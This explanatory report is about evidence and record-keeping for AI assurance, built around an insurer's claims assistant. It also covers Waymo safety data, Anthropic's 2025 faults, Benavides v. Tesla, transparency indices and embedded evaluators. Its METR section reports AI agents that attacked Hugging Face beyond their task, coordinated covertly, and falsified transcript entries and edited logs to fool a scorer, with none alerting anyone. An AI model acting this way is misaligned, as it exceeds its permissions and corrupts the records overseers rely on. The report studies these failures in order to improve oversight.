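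without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse. Showing a 20% improvement, with some deaths along the way, would take about five billion miles. Zhao and colleagues repeated the first calculation with conservative Bayesian inference. Someone with 90% prior confidence that the cars were 100 times safer than people would need 69 million miles, and someone with 10% would need 476 million.

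Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to the 275 million, but it doesn't settle the question about deaths. The company's comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, and the mileage covers more than one version of the software. For more common kinds of crash, the data are now much stronger:

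| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row represents about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance. Chance alone can't explain a gap that large, so the main doubt is whether the two groups are comparable.

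Waymo weights the human crash rates by where in each city its cars drive, the same usage weighting the insurer needs. It can't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers don't include it. The figures exclude freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. The conclusion doesn't depend on this adjustment, since without it the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage about 74%.

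An outside study by IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, reached a similar result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The study covered 50 million Waymo miles, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

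The results for individual cities are less consistent. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's own data on injury crashes, San Francisco has the largest reduction of any city, at 90%. The two analyses cover different years and count different crashes. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the 35% may partly reflect inconsistency in which crashes count as police-reportable. Evidently, the definition of a failure can affect the result as much as the system's behaviour does.

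The same article also objects that the average human driver is too low a standard because the average includes drunk and distracted people. Waymo says that the comparison measures the effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has good figures for how many miles unimpaired people drive. Both positions are reasonable, and the figures support the claim "safer than current traffic" better than "as safe as a careful driver".

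Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, also points out that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The institute's researchers agree that the crash data system needs work. They had to classify written crash descriptions, a method that their study, *Rise of the machines*, calls unsustainable as the fleets grow. The study also limits its conclusions to the driverless vehicles it examined.

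Before each release, Waymo decides in a safety case whether the new software is safe enough. It uses the crash comparison afterwards to check whether its process for making such decisions works. The insurer could use its payment reviews in the same way. After enough releases, it would have a record of how often its confidence before launch was justified, the kind of history it now lacks for setting a prior.

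## Reconstructing a failure from the records

A failure rate shows how often the assistant goes wrong, but the insurer also needs to know why. Suppose that on Monday 16 November the insurer does its weekly comparison with the bank statement and finds that the assistant paid 30 claims twice in the previous week. The assurance case allows one duplicate a week.

### The procedure

1. **Preserve the records.** Staff suspend scheduled deletion, copy the logs, hash the copies and note who made them. To stop further losses, they withdraw the assistant's permission to pay but leave the server running, because a restart could erase temporary files.
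2. **Establish the version.** The weights were those of release 3 all week. But on 9 November an engineer had installed new connecting code on one of the insurer's two servers, and that server handled all 30 claims.
3. **Build a timeline.** Staff merge the insurer's and the bank's entries, correct for differences between the clocks, and mark any estimated times. They start before the first known failure and include every change to the system, however routine. The timeline shows that a storm also began on 9 November and slowed the payment service.
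4. **Form rival explanations.** For each possible cause, staff write down what it would have left in the records, then look.
5. **Replay the failure.** Engineers rerun the claims with payments switched off, changing one thing at a time.
6. **Test a fix.** It has to work on the claims that failed without breaking others.
7. **Correct the assurance case.** The insurer changes every claim, assumption and test that the failure has undermined.

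The fourth step might produce this table:

| Explanation | What it would leave in the records | What staff find |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants filed twice | Two submissions for each loss | One submission each |
| The model asked for two payments | Two payment requests in the model's output | One request each |
| The payment service failed to block repeats | The same reference on both payments | Different references |
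| The new code gives each retry a new reference | A lost confirmation, then a second request with a new reference | This pattern in 28 cases; no full trace for the other two |

When engineers withhold the payment confirmation in the replay, the new code pays twice every time and the old code never does. Neither version pays twice when the confirmation arrives normally. The duplicate payments therefore required both the storm and the new code, and the insurer can fix only the code.

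A week without duplicates after the repair would be weak evidence that it worked, because the payment service may not have lost any confirmations that week. Engineers therefore have to test the repair by deliberately withholding some confirmations. In the assurance case, the insurer finds that its test for duplicates used the old code and that its routine hash check covered only the weights. It extends the check to the connecting code and requires a new test whenever that code changes. It lists the cause of the last two duplicates as probable, because they came from the same server but have no full trace.

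This investigation depends on records the insurer made before anything went wrong. It needs the bank statement, the time of each server change, the payment service's replies, the old code in a form that still runs, and more than a small random sample of full traces.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation, but they found a way to exchange messages. Many of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

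For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They examined about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000.

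Roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased internal model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents downloaded private datasets, but their written reasoning suggests that they went to Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way, and the benchmark's creators estimate that this is true of 30–40% of the target programs. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly. OpenAI was not running that check, so the calculated flags would have passed.

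METR had AI agents analyse 100 of the attackers that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' transcripts. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or transcripts for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully and says the two motives were often hard to separate.

The reasoning also showed that agents often knew the attack was not part of their task. One agent's reason for continuing was "task impossible, peers doing it". METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none alerted anyone.

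### What METR could not see

OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check whether these were enough, METR picked random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. This check, which OpenAI repeated on a larger sample, suggested the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

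For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. METR already had some of them. It could now trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that wrote them, and it estimated that it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. METR did not learn until this visit that some transcripts contained false entries.

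The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions. METR estimated them from moments when an agent saw the time, for example by asking the computer for the date. When METR hid known times and estimated them this way, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

Some records no longer existed. Agents had also used a message board in June. OpenAI erased its contents on 6 July, when it replaced the affected software after a security investigation. METR saw one transcript from before that date. Automatic resets of the agents' working environments removed parts of later transcripts.

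OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. It removed details of the internal model's training, some quantities and information about the resets, and it limited METR to 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise, but readers cannot verify this.

The most serious gap is that METR could not run the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated and made unavailable even to its own researchers. METR therefore couldn't test whether the same agents would have joined the attack if their tasks had been solvable, or if they had known that nobody would check their transcripts. METR's explanation of the agents' motive fits the records well, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed it by experiment.

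The agreement also excluded the question of how training had produced this behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation should try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned remedies address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, also did most of the analysis. It overlooked a large amount of data in an early draft of a figure, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR did not catch it lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so people could not have read them in the time available, but a second model from another company would have been a useful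 check.

### Falsified transcripts

METR found false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or more than 7%. In these entries, the recorded action or result differed from what had happened. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

The true share is probably higher, because METR's search missed some cases it knew about from other evidence. Skilful falsifications would also be harder to find than crude ones. METR thinks that if agents had hidden some falsifications completely, it would also have seen some moderately skilful ones. That inference is reasonable but weaker than a direct check.

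The 7% is a share of transcripts, and most entries in those transcripts may be accurate. It also comes from agents that used the message board, where the methods of falsification spread, so it isn't an estimate of the rate among all the tens of thousands of agents in the experiments.

The agents also edited logs within their reach. The official transcripts that METR read did not come from those logs, but they still contained false entries. A company can therefore collect false information even in a log that an agent cannot edit, if the information comes from a machine that the agent has taken over. A tamper-evident log would preserve such an entry, just as it would preserve the mislabelled policy edition.

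To catch a false entry, an investigator needs a second record from a system the agent does not control. For the claims assistant, a trace might show a payment of £990 to the claimant while the bank's record shows £1,990 to someone else. The two records should also have separate administrators and passwords, or an agent that gained control of one could alter both. METR faced a version of this problem because OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks the agents probably didn't change the messages but can't rule it out.

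### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Claude's answers got worse in August 2025. Although nobody was falsifying anything, the cause was hard to find because three faults overlapped. On 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August.

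The other two faults began in late August. One was a wrong setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other involved the compiler, which translates code into instructions for Google's TPU chips. Engineers had removed an old workaround because they believed they had fixed the problem behind it, but the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug that could make the model discard the most likely next token.

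One reason the company's evaluations missed the decline is that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Averages can also hide a fault that affects few requests. Suppose, with invented success rates, that a correctly routed request succeeds 90% of the time and a misrouted one 60%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the average falls by

0.008 × 30 = 0.24 percentage points

In a test of 10,000 requests, the typical random error is about 0.3 points, enough to hide the effect of 80 misrouted requests on the overall result. But if the log records which server handled each request, engineers can compare those 80 with the rest, and a gap of 30 points would be obvious. The insurer found its faulty connecting code the same way, by sorting the duplicates by server.

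User complaints were confusing too. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, which had seemed routine.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. As a result, the engineers couldn't examine many of the failures they needed to reproduce. The rules protect users from staff who might browse their conversations, and Anthropic plans to develop tools for investigating users' reports without giving up that protection. The insurer could decide in advance how far to relax its own access rules during an investigation.

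The compiler bug was hard to replay because it came and went depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. Engineers finally isolated it with a small program that gave the right result on an ordinary processor and the wrong one on a TPU. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as a precaution. That was sensible because reversing it had little downside, but an assurance case should record the step as a precaution, not a confirmed repair.

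### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S hit a parked vehicle in Key Largo, Florida, killing a 22-year-old woman and severely injuring her boyfriend. The driver said Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, was engaged. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car was travelling at about 62 miles per hour while the driver was bending to look for a dropped phone.

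After a crash, the car normally sends Tesla a "snapshot" of data from its cameras and computers. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how the snapshot from this crash went missing. The injured man and the dead woman's family, who were suing Tesla, began asking for the crash data in May 2023. Tesla searched its servers by the two identifiers it used to index such files, found no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one.

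In 2024 the plaintiffs got the car's computers back from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot, along with evidence that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. The judge found that Tesla had held the data ever since. She did not find enough evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy the data, but she called its failure to find the data negligent and ordered it to pay the related costs.

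Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car had automatically marked its own copy of the crash data for deletion once Tesla confirmed receipt. The plaintiffs' technical expert found the data within minutes in an exact copy of the car computer's storage. Tesla had proposed switching on the original computer, which could have started a software update and overwritten the data.

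The Autopilot computer had probably been switched on before. A Tesla technician who examined the parts in 2019 stated that he had never powered it up, but Tesla later withdrew his statement because the computer had transmitted data during that visit.

Nobody has fully explained what happened to Tesla's own copy. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" it. Law360 reports that an engineer could not explain the deletion. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. The judge had ruled on the missing data three months before the trial.

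The recovered data showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At a steady 62 miles per hour, or 91 feet per second, those detections came about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs also said separate radar data showed a detection at more than 350 feet, or nearly four seconds before impact.

Both sides used the recovered data. Tesla argued that an attentive driver would have had time to react, and an expert witness for the company testified that the driver had overridden Autopilot. The plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. The data could show what the car had detected and planned, but not how much responsibility a distracted driver should bear. The jury put Tesla's share of the blame at 33% and ordered it to pay $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

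*Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (Marquette University Law School, 2025) reports that a central complaint about the design was that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. Crash data alone could not settle that point, because the plaintiffs also needed to show which roads the system was meant for, which an operating-domain statement is meant to specify. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla's appeal was still pending in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) recorded the Chamber's brief asking the court to overturn the award.

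### Which records mattered

| Case | Most useful records | Missing | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Written reasoning, matched with the message board | A working copy of the main model; messages from before 6 July | False entries; the first selection of transcripts |
| Anthropic's faults | A small program that reproduced the compiler bug | Conversations that engineers could not open | Average scores; contradictory complaints |
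| Tesla's crash | The snapshot recovered from the car | An explanation of the deletion | A failed search; a technician's statement |

The misleading records were mostly genuine. Tesla's search did return nothing, and Anthropic's scores did look normal, but people wrongly treated these results as evidence that there was nothing to find. Staff should therefore log where they searched, which identifiers they used, and whether the same search finds a record they know exists.

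The insurer can test its ability to reconstruct payments before a failure occurs. Each quarter, someone could pick 20 old payments at random from the bank statement and try to reconstruct each one, including replaying it on the version of the system that made it. If three attempts fail because a supplier has deleted its logs or the old code no longer runs, the insurer would probably be unable to explain a similar share of real failures. It would still have time to change the supplier's contract or repair the archive.

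## Judging whether the record is complete enough to rely on

After the insurer repairs its connecting code and corrects the assurance case, it gives the file on its next release to a reviewer, perhaps an outside auditor or the director who must approve the release. The reviewer took no part in the work, so a large part of the review is noticing what is missing from the file.

### Five checks

The reviewer can work through five questions, starting with the cheapest to answer:

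1. Does each part of the claim have evidence?
2. Does that evidence concern this version of the system?
3. Who produced it, and would a bad result have cost them anything?
4. What is missing?
5. What result would the insurer have reported as bad news?

The order saves work, because if the engineers tested the wrong release, it hardly matters who they were.

METR (2026) wrote separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone who cites METR's opinion needs to know which version it concerns.

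The fourth question is easier to answer if the file shows why an entry is blank, because an empty box beside "outside tests" could have several meanings. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) write "None" where they confirmed that something doesn't exist, "None found" where they found no public information, and "Not applicable" where the question is irrelevant to the product.

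The fifth question is easy to skip. A test supports a claim only if it could have counted against it, so the reviewer should look for a pass mark written down before the test and ask what happened to any results that missed it. A record that a test took place is weak evidence on its own. Staufer and colleagues note that HubSpot, which sells software for building business agents, had a security firm try to break into its product but published neither the method nor the results.

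### A file with three gaps

Suppose release 4 has been in service for four weeks and has received 80,000 claims. A shortened, invented file might contain these items:

| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Release 4 makes at most one wrong payment per 1,000 claims received, on typed English claims under household policies |
| 2. Signed release list | Weights 9f3a, instructions version 14, connecting code 5d70 |
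| 3. Test report | By the engineers: one wrong payment on 2,000 unseen claims. Weights 9f3a, instructions version 14, connecting code 41ce |
| 4. Duplicate test | By the engineers: 500 payment confirmations withheld, no second payments. Connecting code 5d70 |
| 5. Payment review | By claims handlers: 3,180 claims drawn at random, 3,000 re-examined, none paid wrongly |
| 6. Attack test | By an outside security firm, on the files in item 2: "No critical findings" |
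| 7. Claim count | 410 claims sent to staff as outside the operating domain; no others found in a random 1,000 of the rest |

The first question raises no problem. Items 3 and 5 concern the assistant's decisions on honest claims, item 4 concerns duplicates, item 6 concerns fraud, and item 7 concerns the operating domain.

The reviewer finds the first gap by comparing hashes. The engineers ran the 2,000 test claims with connecting code 41ce, but the code in service is 5d70. The weights match, so a reviewer who checked only those would miss the difference, as the insurer did in November. If the two versions differ only in how they handle retries, the test results probably still apply to the assistant's decisions. If the new code also changes which documents reach the model, the engineers need to repeat the test.

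The answer to the third question reveals no gap in the record but weakens two items in it. The engineers tested their own work. The handlers reviewed the payments, but they report to the head of claims, who set the £2,000 limit for automatic payment. The reviewer can ask how many planted errors the handlers caught.

The second gap is in the payment review, where the handlers skipped 180 claims without recording why. When the reviewer asks, the handlers explain that the complaints team had those files. Disputed claims are probably more likely than average to contain errors. The handlers found no errors in the 3,000 claims they reviewed, which supports an upper limit on the error rate of one wrong payment per 1,000 with 95% confidence. A single error among the missing 180 would raise that limit to about 1.5 per 1,000. Reviewing them would take nine hours.

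The third gap is in the attack test. The security firm's contract defines a critical finding as one that gives the attacker control of the server. Getting the assistant to pay a false invoice for £1,900 counts as "moderate", and the firm listed its moderate findings in an appendix that the insurer left out. The firm could therefore report "no critical findings" however many frauds succeeded.

The reviewer should give a verdict on each sub-claim instead of grading the whole file. The evidence on duplicates is sound, and the evidence on honest claims could be made sound with a few days' work. The evidence on fraud is almost useless until the appendix arrives. In the meantime, the insurer could lower the limit for automatic payment to £500, the option it rejected in March.

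### How complete published records are

The insurer's reviewer can ask for the missing appendix, but people who rely on published records usually have to work with what is there. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much companies disclose about their main models. Staufer and colleagues measured disclosure for AI agents, and *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covers model cards, the descriptions that developers post with a model.

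| Study | Sample | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies, out of 23 contacted | 100 indicators, such as data sources and test methods | Average of 41 out of 100; IBM highest at 95, xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14 |
| Staufer and colleagues | 30 widely used agents | 45 fields for each agent, eight of them on safety | No information for 17% of all fields and 56% of safety fields |
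| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 model cards on Hugging Face | 11 topics, each at one of three levels of completeness | Over 90% covered the model's architecture; about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially |

The transparency index gives no credit for vague answers. The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index, quotes OpenAI's statement that it trained two models on public information, material from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers. The statement scored 0 for data acquisition methods.

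The average score fell from 58 in 2024, but the two averages are not directly comparable because Wan and colleagues had rewritten the indicators and added companies. Some companies did become less open, however. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power it used for training, but did not in 2025.

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data, so outsiders can't rule out that leaked questions, like those in Marin's mathematics data, affected the published scores. The insurer also can't assume that a model with downloadable weights comes with open records, since DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged only 30.

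Records on agents are even less complete. Staufer and colleagues found no published results from the developers' own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents they reviewed. Only four agents had a safety document that covered the agent itself and not just the model inside it. Products for businesses, the kind an insurer might buy, lacked information for 66% of the safety fields. Some developers may have run tests without publishing the results. The researchers relied on public information and developers' corrections, received substantive comments on only four agents, and did not test the agents themselves.

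Model cards often mention safety without evidence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content" that appear without any description of the tests, the failures or the conditions that caused them. It also found that popularity explains less than 1% of the variation in how thorough models' documentation is, so a high download count doesn't indicate good records.

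*Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 cards for popular models and found content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12. The cards had a median length of about 1,040 words, more than twice the median for popular models in general, so the share may be lower among other cards. The usual template may partly explain the omissions. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), the standard model card has nine sections and explicitly provides for security only under ethical considerations.

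These studies measure disclosure rather than robustness. IBM's score of 95 means that an outsider has more to check, but it isn't evidence that IBM's models make fewer mistakes.

### Duties to keep records and duties to show them

The EU's AI Act mainly requires companies to keep records. The provider of a high-risk system has to:

- write technical documentation before the system goes on the market, keep it up to date, and retain it for ten years (Articles 11 and 18);
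- build the system to log events automatically, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months (Articles 12 and 19);
- collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use, following a written plan (Article 72).

The technical documentation must include the robustness measures and dated, signed test reports. Organisations that use a high-risk system must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The insurer might keep full traces for a year, twice that minimum.

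The duties to show these records are narrower. An authority can request the documentation and logs, and a business customer must receive instructions that include the system's expected accuracy and robustness. The public sees much less, mostly a short entry in an EU database for some systems.

These duties don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. They may never apply to the claims assistant, because the insurance uses on the list are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, not household claims. The insurer can still use them as a checklist.

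Three American state laws concentrate on what developers of the most capable models must show:

| Law | What large developers must show | From |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A public safety framework and a report on each new model; serious incidents to the state within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A public safety framework; serious incidents to the state within 72 hours | January 2027 |
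| Illinois's SB 315 | Evidence for an annual independent audit | 2028 |

SB 53 also links the duty to publish documents with the duty to keep records. A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator can then compare the two versions. Nobody may be able to check a published document later if the law doesn't also require the company to keep the underlying records, and records that a company has to keep but not publish may go unread until something goes wrong.

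### Who checks the file

A company that reviews its own records has the best access to them but also the strongest reason to be lenient. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of using AI to automate its research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models then in use was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

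METR had also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Readers of the public report couldn't tell how uncertain the company was.

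A paid auditor has a professional reputation to protect, but the client chooses the auditor, sets the scope and can hire someone else next year. The definition of "critical" in the insurer's contract with its security firm was enough to make the result useless, even if the firm was honest. Under a better contract, the auditor would choose the samples, receive the same fee whatever the result, and send the complete report to the insurer's board.

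Some AI companies have recently invited outside assessors to work on their premises. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The terms differ between assessors, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out one agreement in detail.

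| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like", for six people | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests, transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | METR publishes its results; Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but can't publish results on internal-only models |

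Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing costs and approves the staff who take part. Transluce will publicly report which access requests OpenAI refused, and the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee will receive the unredacted findings.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. Some pilots go further than others. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months and examining models during training, testing and internal use.

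Early access matters because some failures happen before there is a finished model to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument about the attack on Hugging Face, which it says tests of a final version could not have caught. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it provides such assessments, but the conclusion fits METR's finding that most of the attackers were copies of an unreleased model.

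Giving an assessor wide access doesn't guarantee that the public sees the evidence. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over 11 weeks, and about 15 interviews, to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative.

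METR was still able to share its main conclusions and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust. They had less such assurance in June, when OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

Independence also depends on money and on who chooses the assessor. Anthropic's criteria exclude assessors who hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. But it works with the consulting firm Accenture, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. A partner with that much invested in a joint programme might find it harder to deliver bad news. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for assessors' access or reporting,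 and no settled way to fund them.

Few companies will attract a team like METR's, so the insurer's realistic choice is a paid audit on better terms. The auditor can still list every refused request.

### How much to disclose

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims about this that an outsider could clearly verify or disprove. Other researchers therefore need to see the evidence itself.

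Some of the information would help malicious users or competitors, so Anthropic's approach is to give outside experts deep access and have them publish their reasoned conclusions. How well this works depends on what the experts are judging. The method for counting wrong payments is settled, so an auditor's signed statement that 3,000 random claims contained no wrong payments tells readers most of what they need to know. Conclusions about the pace of AI research are harder to take on trust. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

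Trade secrets are an obstacle to a complete record. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, from people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI feared embedded assessors might take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included barring assessors from working at two companies at once and having company staff observe them. But a source told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can be the same information an assessor needs to judge risk. These measures would do little about that harder problem. Publishing some of the information after a delay might help, since technical secrets tend to lose value as newer models appear.

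Security justifies withholding some details but seldom a whole result. The insurer could publish who the attackers in its test represented, how many attempts they had and how often they succeeded, while keeping the successful invoices private. It should also keep each repair firm's monthly payment cap secret.

The burden on small developers is harder to judge. Writer and AI21 Labs, which are far smaller than Meta or OpenAI, were among the three highest scorers in the transparency index, so openness doesn't require a giant company. But both are well funded, so their scores are weak evidence of what a firm of five people could manage. The EU Act eases this burden by letting small companies use a simplified form for technical documentation, and the main duties under the American laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

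Much of the work is in preparing reports for outsiders rather than making the records. A small developer's tools can save hashes, settings and full test results automatically. If the developer has never tested its product against deliberate attack, it can write "not tested" in the file. This takes little time and lets a customer, such as an insurer, arrange its own test.
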